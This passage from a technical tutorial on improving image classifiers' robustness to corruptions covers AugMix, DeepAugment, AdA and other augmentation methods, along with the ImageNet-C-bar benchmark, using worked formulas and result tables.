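A network that improves on simulated fog without training on it has learned something that extends beyond one corruption function. Many augmentation methods are designed to achieve this by changing the training images in ways that differ from the 15 test corruptions. AugMix, from 2019, is the best known. Later methods repaint the training images, pass them through damaged neural networks or blend them with fractals. None of these methods uses the benchmark's own corruption functions, but some produce images that look a lot like its corruptions, so the degree of separation between training and test varies by method.

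### How AugMix alters an image

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) takes its image operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of changes that gives the best accuracy. It leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, because they overlap with ImageNet-C. It also uses no noise or blur. The released code keeps nine operations. Five move pixels by rotating the image or by shifting or shearing it horizontally or vertically. Of the other four, posterising reduces the number of colour levels, solarising inverts the brightest pixels, and autocontrast and equalising spread the colour values over a wider range.

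For each training image, the program works through four steps:

1. It draws three chains of operations. A chain has one, two or three operations with equal probability, and an operation such as rotation gets a random strength.
2. It applies each chain separately to the original image.
3. It averages the three results with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. It blends this average with the original, which gets a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

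$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)\qquad\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

The three weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ comes from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, $\alpha=1$, all divisions of the weight among the chains are equally likely, as are all values of $m$. On average, the original image gets half the weight and each chain gets a sixth.

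Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the three chains turn it into 160, 90 and 200, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is $80+27+40=147$. With $m=0.4$, the final value is $0.4\times100+0.6\times147=128.2$. The chains changed the pixel by as much as 100, but the blended value differs from the original by only 28.2.

The blending is meant to keep the image recognisable. Applying many operations in a single chain also produces variety, but it soon makes the image unrealistic. Even a single operation can make the label wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an operation swaps its colours. Anyone who adds operations to the list should therefore look at some of the results first.

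### The consistency loss

During training, the network receives three versions of each image: the original and two independently made AugMix copies. It returns a list of class probabilities for each version, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which compares the prediction for the original image with the label $y$. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the three lists differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To compute the divergence, the program first averages the lists and then measures how far each one is from the average:

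$$M=\tfrac13\left(p_{\text{orig}}+p_1+p_2\right)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, toucan and hornbill, and the network gives (0.9, 0.1) for the original toucan photograph, (0.6, 0.4) for one copy and (0.3, 0.7) for the other. The average $M$ is (0.6, 0.4). The three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, so the divergence, their average, is about 0.137 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The classification loss for the original is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105. With $\lambda=1$, the total is 0.242, more than half of it from the disagreement among the three predictions.

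The divergence has an upper limit, so one badly distorted copy can't dominate the training. Hendrycks and colleagues give the limit as the logarithm of the number of classes. The divergence between three lists of probabilities also can't exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which is a tighter limit when there are more than three classes.

The formula uses the label only for the original image. The network's predictions for the copies have to match its prediction for the original, even if that prediction is wrong. A network that returned the same probabilities for every image would have a divergence of zero, and only the classification term prevents this.

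### What AugMix achieved

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix lowered the error rate from 29.0% to 12.5%, averaged over four network architectures. The next best method was Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion, at 23.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, AugMix lowered the error rate from 55.6% to 38.3%. The error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, going from 5.4% to 5.1%. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely on CIFAR-10-C, with the typical gap falling from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

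The next table shows the ImageNet results from the same experiments, all with ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| AutoAugment without the overlapping operations | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| The same operations, chosen at random | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Uniform noise on a patch of the image | 24.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
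| Stylized-ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

(The text of the paper gives 64.1 as the mCE in the last row, but the 15 printed corruption errors average 64.9.)

The lower flip rate counts as a real gain because clean error and mCE also improved. AugMix trains on shifts and rotations, which ImageNet-P also tests, so some of the ImageNet-P result is not held out. The flip rate fell from 43% to 25% for shifts, but it fell by a similar proportion for perturbations that AugMix doesn't use, from 66% to 38% for snow and from 62% to 30% for motion blur.

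To find out which parts of the method matter, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of them.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing, without the loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

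On CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. Mixing adds 3.9 points, and the loss then adds 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing and the loss add nearly equal amounts, 3.8 and 3.9 points. On ImageNet, by contrast, random operations lower mCE by only 4.5 points, and the full method lowers it by another 7.7. Skipping the loss to save computation would therefore probably reduce robustness more on ImageNet than the CIFAR-10-C results suggest.

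AugMix also avoided the main drawback of training on Gaussian noise, that it made networks worse in fog and at low contrast. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered corruption error from 75% to 67% in fog and from 79% to 58% at low contrast. Hendrycks and colleagues also repeated the test in which Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The AugMix network made far fewer errors at medium and high frequencies and stayed robust at low ones.

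### Different functions, similar pictures

AugMix's largest gains on ImageNet-C were for low contrast and for motion blur, where the corruption error fell from 84% to 66%. The blending step may explain both. Averaging several versions of a picture tends to pull light and dark pixels towards the middle, which lowers contrast. Averaging a picture with shifted copies of itself leaves doubled outlines, much as camera movement does during an exposure. ImageNet-C's zoom blur is itself an average of enlarged copies, and its error fell from 80% to 66%. AugMix left out the contrast and blur operations, but the training images still showed some of their effects. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to check the method on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions differ more from the augmentations.

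By default, the version of AugMix in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, includes the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations that Hendrycks and colleagues removed. It also has no consistency loss. To use the published method, a user has to switch those operations off and write the loss separately.

This may be why results for AugMix vary so much. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) with standard PyTorch modules. AugMix lowered mCE from 76.7% to 72.8%, a third of the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues got with 180 epochs. The missing loss and the shorter training would both reduce the gain.

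The baseline mCE also varies between papers. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6% in the AugMix experiments and 76.7% in most other papers, with the same clean error of 23.9%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports both figures and attributes the higher one to a different codebase. In its own comparison, AugMix lowers mCE from 76.7% to 65.3%. That gain of 11.4 points is close to the 12.2 originally reported, although the AugMix scores differ by more than three points. Comparing gains measured within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing scores from different papers.

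### Stylized-ImageNet

Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which noise, blur and compression all damage. They may recognise an elephant more by its skin than by its outline. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced Stylized-ImageNet, which makes texture an unreliable cue. A style-transfer network repaints each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. An elephant keeps its shape but may take on the brushwork of a seascape, so the classifier has to learn the shape.

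The repainting happens inside a neural network. An encoder turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. For each map, the program replaces the photograph's mean and spread with those of the painting:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\left(\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}\right)+\mu(s)$$

Here $c$ is a feature map of the photograph, $s$ is the matching map of the painting, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the photograph's map contains the values 2, 4 and 6, and the painting's map has a mean of 10 and twice the standard deviation, the new values are 6, 10 and 14. Their order and relative spacing stay the same, which preserves the layout of the scene. A decoder turns the new maps back into an image.

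In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues found that style transfer lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. In the AugMix experiments, it lowered mCE by almost as much, 7.3 points, but clean accuracy fell further, by 3.3 points. Corruption error fell by 14 to 15 points for the three noise types and for pixelation, all of which disturb fine texture. It stayed the same for zoom blur and changed by only one point for fog and brightness. This fits the idea that style transfer mainly reduces the network's dependence on texture.

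### DeepAugment

DeepAugment distorts an image by passing it through a damaged neural network. Hendrycks and colleagues use two networks, EDSR, which enlarges pictures and fills in detail, and CAE, which compresses pictures and restores them. Either network normally returns a picture close to the original. Before a picture passes through, the program randomly sets some of the network's weights to zero, reverses their signs or swaps their positions. It also interferes with the signals between layers. The result usually still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears or patterns that would be hard to write down as a list of operations.

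The program draws new weight distortions about once every 20 images and saves the output. Each network produces one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the originals. The following results are for ResNet-50 at full image size.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
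| Style transfer | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66 | 69 | 62 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 59 | 60 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 76.8 | 67.0 | 58 | 73 | 63 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 76.5 | 64.0 | 56 | 71 | 46 |
| DeepAugment, both networks | 76.7 | 60.4 | 49 | 65 | 48 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 46 | 50 | 43 |

(The last three columns give corruption errors, so lower is better.)

DeepAugment was better than AugMix on noise and pixelation, and AugMix was better on motion blur. The combination beat both on all three, which suggests that the network learns partly different things from each method. The combination lowered mCE by 23.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.3 points. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, it lowered mCE from 66.7% to 44.5% and raised clean accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%.

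Although CAE is a compression network, using it alone barely changed the corruption error for JPEG, which went from 77% to 78%. Using EDSR alone lowered it to 67%. The purpose of an image-to-image network is evidently a poor guide to which corruptions it will help with.

### PixMix and PRIME

PixMix, which Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues published in 2022, varies training photographs by mixing in pictures unrelated to the task. The main source is fractals, computer-generated patterns with detail at every scale, and the other is feature visualisations, images that researchers generate to activate particular parts of a neural network. The program starts with the training photograph, or an altered copy of it, and runs a random number of rounds. In each round it combines the current picture with a fractal, a feature visualisation or another altered copy, by weighted addition or multiplication.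 Unlike Mixup, PixMix adds no second object, so the label stays the same.

IPMix, a 2024 method, mixes in similar pictures. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) cites its published accuracy of 91.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 71.4% on CIFAR-100-C, with clean accuracy of 96.0% and 80.6%. In the paper's own runs, AugMix reached 86.6% and 63.0% on the corrupted sets. The IPMix network was larger, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the method.

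PRIME (Modas and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list of named operations with three broad families of transformation. The first applies a random filter, which strengthens some spatial frequencies and weakens others. The second warps the image along a smooth random pattern. The third remaps the colour values along a smooth random curve. Within each family, PRIME chooses the transformation as randomly as possible within a limit on its strength, then blends the results much as AugMix does. These few mathematical families can cover many possible changes, so nobody has to think of each one individually.

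The breadth of PRIME's three families of transformations makes it harder to claim that PRIME avoids the test corruptions. A random filter can produce a mild blur, a smooth random warp works much like ImageNet-C's elastic transformation, and a colour curve can lower contrast. This overlap is welcome in a working system, but it makes a high ImageNet-C score weaker evidence of how a classifier will handle corruptions outside those families.

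### AdA: searching for the worst distortion

DeepAugment damages its networks at random. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, instead search for the damage that most confuses the classifier. Their method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \max_{r(\delta)\le\nu}\ \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x'),\,y\right),\qquad x'=c_{\phi+\delta}(x)$$

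where $c_\phi$ is an image-to-image network with weights $\phi$, $\delta$ is the change to those weights, $r(\delta)$ is the size of that change, and $x'$ is the distorted image. The program adjusts $\delta$ step by step to raise the classifier's loss on the distorted image, then trains the classifier on that image. This is adversarial training with the changes made to a network's weights instead of to pixels.

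The size of $\delta$ needs the limit $\nu$, since otherwise the network could turn every image black. Calian and colleagues measure the change in each layer relative to that layer's weights and limit the largest of these ratios:

$$r(\delta)=\max_i\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}$$

For CIFAR-10, changing each layer's weights by at most 1.5% ($\nu=0.015$) gave enough variety. Each distorted image was also compared with the original, and the distortion was weakened if the two were too different.

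Calian and colleagues tried four image-to-image networks, separately and together, on ImageNet images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. Because the images are smaller, these scores can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| AdA with U-Net | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| AdA with CAE | 56.7 | 86.4 |
| AdA with EDSR | 73.1 | 79.6 |
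| AdA with VQ-VAE | 60.3 | 78.3 |
| AdA with all four | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| AugMix | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| AdA with all four, AugMix and DeepAugment | 69.3 | 62.9 |

VQ-VAE is a network that rebuilds a picture from a limited set of small pieces. The version of AdA that uses it lowered mCE by 4.1 points but reduced clean accuracy by 14.6 points. VQ-VAE removes fine detail, so the classifier probably learned not to rely on detail that it needs for clean photographs.

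Converting mCE back to accuracy shows how poor this exchange is. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, accuracy rose from about 35.0% to 38.1%, a gain of 3.1 points. If $a$ is the clean accuracy lost and $b$ is the accuracy gained on corrupted images, the method helps overall only when the share of corrupted images exceeds

$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

For VQ-VAE, the break-even share of corrupted images is $14.6/(14.6+3.1)$, or about 82%. AdA with all four networks lost 1.7 points on clean images and gained 5.5 on corrupted ones, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about 23% of images are corrupted. The calculation assumes the benchmark's mix of corruptions and strengths.

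On its own, AdA was usually less effective than AugMix or DeepAugment, which Calian and colleagues list as a limitation. On CIFAR-10-C, AdA with EDSR had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 12.3% for AugMix and 11.9% for DeepAugment. Combining all three methods lowered the error rate to 7.8%, but AugMix and DeepAugment together reached 8.0% without AdA, with clean accuracy half a point higher. AdA's computationally intensive search for the worst case therefore added little on CIFAR-10-C, though on ImageNet it lowered the mCE of the combined methods by more than seven points. AdA also gave some protection against small adversarial changes. When an attacker could change each CIFAR-10 colour value by at most 1/255, AdA with EDSR kept 72.4% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for ordinary training.

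Calian and colleagues also give a condition under which such methods should work on corruptions unknown in advance. Let $\alpha$ be the unknown distribution of corruptions the classifier will meet in use, and $\beta$ the distribution of distortions in training. Every set of corruptions with nonzero probability under $\alpha$ must also have nonzero probability under $\beta$, and no distortion may change the correct label. An idealised DeepAugment then approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grows, provided the classifier is flexible enough. The same holds for an idealised AdA if its search always finds the worst distortion.

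To test how closely the condition holds, they took 640 CIFAR-10 images and adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE until the output looked as much as possible like each image's corrupted version. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, EDSR averaged 0.91 and CAE 0.84. Both reproduced most of the 15 corruption types well but had trouble with brightness and snow. The networks' ability to approximate most test corruptions supports the theory, but it also weakens the claim that those corruptions are new to the classifier. The experiment doesn't show how often DeepAugment's training images resembled the test corruptions, because random damage to the weights may never produce the near copy of Gaussian blur that a deliberate search can find.

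### Learning a shift from examples

All the methods described so far rely on someone's idea of a useful distortion. An operator who has examples of the change that matters, such as photographs taken through a wet windscreen, can instead train a generator to imitate it, then apply the learned change to every labelled training image.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, do this with pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the change. An encoder summarises the difference within a pair as a short list of numbers $z$. A generator $g$ receives the original image $x$ and $z$, and learns to reproduce the changed image. After training, $z$ works like a set of dials. The learned perturbation set for an image contains everything the generator can produce while the dials stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of zero:

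$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

A classifier can then train on random members of this set or on the worst member that a search finds. The pairs need no class labels, but both images in a pair must show the same scene. Such pairs are easy to produce in software but hard to collect outdoors. A camera on a tripod can photograph the same room under different lights, but nobody can photograph the same moment of a horse's gallop both with and without fog.

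In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) train a generator on two unpaired collections of images, for example street scenes in clear weather and other street scenes in snow. The generator learns to translate an image from one collection into the style of the other, with a setting $\delta$ that controls how the change looks. They describe three ways to train the classifier on the translated images: choose $\delta$ at random, try several random values and keep the one with the highest loss, or use gradient ascent to search for the value with the highest loss. Only the clear-weather images need class labels.

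With unmatched collections, the generator can learn to change the objects as well as the weather if, for example, the snowy pictures contain more sledges and fewer bicycles. The label may then be wrong, so the user should inspect a sample of the output for such changes.

If a learned generator is trained on examples made with ImageNet-C's own functions, the resulting score belongs with those of networks trained on the test corruptions. A learned generator makes sense for a known shift at a particular site, but each additional shift needs new examples.

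Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *VITA*, train a generator without examples of any real shift. They make slightly altered copies of training images, for instance by rotating them five degrees, and other copies with small adversarial changes. They subtract each original from its copy, add the difference to another image, and train the generator to turn the result into a realistic picture. The generator supplies half of each batch used to train the classifier, and that training also includes AugMix's consistency loss. Averaged over the four architectures used in the AugMix experiments, the error was 9.7% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 12.5% for AugMix, and 34.4% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 38.3%.

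### Stronger combinations in 2025 and 2026

Recent gains have come mostly from combining known methods. Siedel and colleagues combine three. A diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, supplies up to a million synthetic training images. Style transfer repaints some of the real and synthetic images using styles from 1,000 paintings. TrivialAugment then applies one randomly chosen operation from AutoAugment's list at a random strength. The table shows accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet.

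| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| TrivialAugment and style transfer | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100-C comes from TrivialAugment, which draws from AutoAugment's full list of augmentations, including brightness and contrast, two of the test corruptions. In other runs, Siedel and colleagues excluded the test's noise types from the noise they added, but the overlap in brightness and contrast remains, so their results aren't fully comparable with those of the original AugMix.

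Adding the synthetic images to the other two ingredients yields a gain of 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.6 points on Tiny ImageNet-C. The gain is probably larger on Tiny ImageNet-C because those synthetic images came from a diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet, which has about 12 times as many photographs as Tiny ImageNet. The classifier therefore benefits indirectly from photographs outside its own training set. Synthetic images alone raise its clean accuracy by more than 11 points.

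With 600 epochs of training and the best additions for each dataset, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.2% on Tiny ImageNet-C. NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with Mixup, added noise and the consistency loss, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3%. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for their experiments, which slightly inflates the method's results and matters most for its narrow lead on CIFAR-10-C. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the method raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 54.6% to 62.0%.

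A better image-quality score did not mean that synthetic images were better for training. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Applying style transfer to half of the synthetic CIFAR-100 images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet robustness was highest at that setting. Users therefore can't select synthetic data by FID alone and have to train a classifier to see how well the data works.

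Combining more methods doesn't always help. In Siedel and colleagues' experiments, adding Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 2.5 points. In the AugMix experiments, adding Mixup raised the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Blending an image too many times may leave too little of the object.

Suppress and Diversify, a 2026 method from Yang and colleagues, modifies the network and can be added to any augmentation. In the first epochs, it compares the first layers' responses to clean and corrupted images and saves the group of filters that responds most consistently. It then keeps the more stable half of that group and replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the stable filters. Training then continues as usual.

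| Training for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE | Clean accuracy with the method | mCE with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 67.7 |
| Modern training recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 79.5 | 61.5 |

The method lowered mCE in every row and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Its selection step requires corrupted images, so its value as evidence about unfamiliar corruptions depends on which functions produce those images.

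The modern recipe combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and several other techniques over 600 epochs. It lowers mCE by 10.2 points and raises clean accuracy by five, so a project that still uses the old 90-epoch recipe could start there. The best ResNet-50 mCE in this table, 61.5%, is still worse than the 53.6% that DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached in 2020. Both comparisons start from an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7%, so the scores should be roughly comparable. The newer network is 3.7 points more accurate on clean images, but the older one is roughly six points more accurate on corrupted images. By the earlier formula, the older combination is better only if more than about 37% of the images are corrupted.

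### Choosing a method

AugMix is the easiest starting point because it needs no extra data or models and didn't reduce clean accuracy in these experiments. DeepAugment is worth adding if there is room to store two more copies of the training set. Training a generator makes more sense for users who have examples of one recurring shift. If a method has several settings, users should tune them on the four validation corruptions. Tuning is harder with synthetic images. Siedel and colleagues point out that their diffusion models had already been trained on the photographs set aside for validation, which makes a high share of synthetic images look better than it is.

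The clean accuracies in the table compare ordinary training with the method and come from ResNet-50 on ImageNet unless the row names another dataset.

| Method | Extra data or models | What needs tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | none | little; mCE is stable across settings | 76.1% → 77.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | paintings and a style-transfer network | strength and share of repainted images | 76.1% → 74.6% |
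| DeepAugment | two image-to-image networks | distortions written by hand for each network | 76.1% → 76.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | two image-to-image networks | the same distortions | 76.1% → 75.8% |
| PixMix | fractals and feature visualisations | number of rounds and blending strength | 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for the similar IPMix |
| PRIME | none | strength of each family | depends on the strengths |
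| AdA with four networks | four image-to-image networks | size limit for each network | 74.9% → 73.2% at 128 × 128 pixels |
| Learned perturbation sets | matched pairs showing the shift | generator and radius $\epsilon$ | depends on the generator |
| Model-based training | two unmatched collections, one showing the shift | generator and range of $\delta$ | depends on the generator |
| Stylised synthetic images | a diffusion model, paintings and a style-transfer network | shares of synthetic and repainted images, for each dataset | 77.4% → 82.4% on CIFAR-100 |
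| Suppress and Diversify | corrupted images for selecting filters | number of filters to keep | 75.7% → 74.5% |

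## Testing on corruptions unlike the augmentations

An augmentation method can leave out every function in ImageNet-C and still produce training images that look like the benchmark's corruptions. AugMix, for example, overlays shifted copies of an image, which can resemble motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested whether such a resemblance improves the score. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with a single type of image operation, none of which was motion blur. For every training image, they made random versions with that operation and overlaid them. On images with motion blur, the networks trained with geometric operations such as shifts clearly outperformed a network trained on clean images. The networks trained with colour operations did no better than the clean one.

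Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions would allow all of these networks. Mintun and colleagues argue that an augmentation that is merely similar to a test corruption needs the same care as an identical one, and they propose a way to measure the similarity.

### Minimal sample distance

Two functions can change the pixels differently and still have a similar effect on a picture. Mintun and colleagues therefore compare effects inside a neural network trained with only the default augmentations. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, just before the class scores, for an image $x$. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in those numbers:

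$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

The distance between the average of an augmentation scheme's many transformations and the average of a corruption predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on images with either impulse noise or motion blur, varying the proportions, and testing on impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. Their explanation is that networks can often memorise rare examples, so a small fraction of noisy images is enough.

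For this reason they measure the distance from the corruption to the nearest augmentation and call it the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $A$ is a finite sample of transformations drawn from it, and $p_c$ is one corruption type at one severity. The random versions $c$ of that corruption are averaged. On CIFAR-10, $A$ contained 100,000 transformations.

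Suppose a single number describes each transformation, and the corruption's average is 10. A narrow scheme that always produces 7 is 3 away, measured by either the distance between averages or the minimal sample distance. A broad scheme that produces −10, 0 and 10 equally often averages 0, so the distance between averages is 10, but its minimal sample distance is 0 because one of its values is 10. Judging by the mixing experiment, the broad scheme should protect better against this corruption. Some of its values are also close to other corruptions.

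A minimum over 100,000 samples can depend on one chance match that a training run might never draw, but another experiment suggests that this matters less than it seems. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations and trained networks on small fixed subsets of them, without the consistency loss. About 1,000 transformations chosen at random gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as ordinary AugMix sampling, which would produce about five million. Using only the transformations closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about 1%, and using only the most distant ones lowered it by about 5%. Whether a scheme contains a similar transformation therefore matters much more than how often it appears, and adding unrelated operations does little harm.

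### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues tested how well the distance predicts errors by training a separate network on each subset of AugMix's nine operations, which gives $2^9=512$ schemes. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked the schemes by distance and by error. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, ranging from 0.65 for snow to 0.90 for impulse noise. It was only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot between photographs, so the network's features may represent it poorly. Features from a different network, VGG-19, gave similar results overall but a correlation of only 0.08 for brightness. A small distance is therefore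 not a very useful warning for these three types.

The correlations alone could have a simpler cause. Schemes with more operations produce more varied samples, which lowers their distance to every corruption, and these schemes may also train better networks in general. The results for single operations make this explanation less likely. Adding solarising, which inserts bright pixels, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Adding horizontal shifts brought it much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise.

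Published methods mostly follow the same pattern. Patch Gaussian is close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. AutoAugment is close to low contrast and defocus blur. Fog is an exception, since AutoAugment's distance to fog does not predict its error on fog.

### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If resemblance explains part of a score, a fairer test needs corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar in four steps:

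1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to people.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions at five severities. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For every corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, using the averages of both.
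4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to a set's distance, repeated the procedure five times and kept the top ten.

Without the second step, the procedure would probably have picked the hardest corruptions at their highest strengths, because strong distortions tend to lie far from everything. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they did not choose corruptions to make those methods look bad.

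The next table gives ResNet-50's error rates in percent, averaged over all corruption types and severities without dividing by AlexNet's errors. The program corrupted the images in memory. Gains are measured against the first row.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
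| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(The last three rows use networks that their developers released, with different training settings, so their gains are approximate.)

Every method loses part of its gain on the new corruptions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically equal on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 13%. The ordinary network does about equally well on both sets, so the new one isn't harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower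 on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

All seven methods in the table still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is the best on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. Broad methods mostly kept more of their gain than those built around noise, as the minimal sample distance would predict.

### What the average hides

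The surviving gains come mostly from a few corruptions. These are the errors on each type in ImageNet-C-bar, in percent.

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | ANT | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency pattern | 79.0 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 48.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
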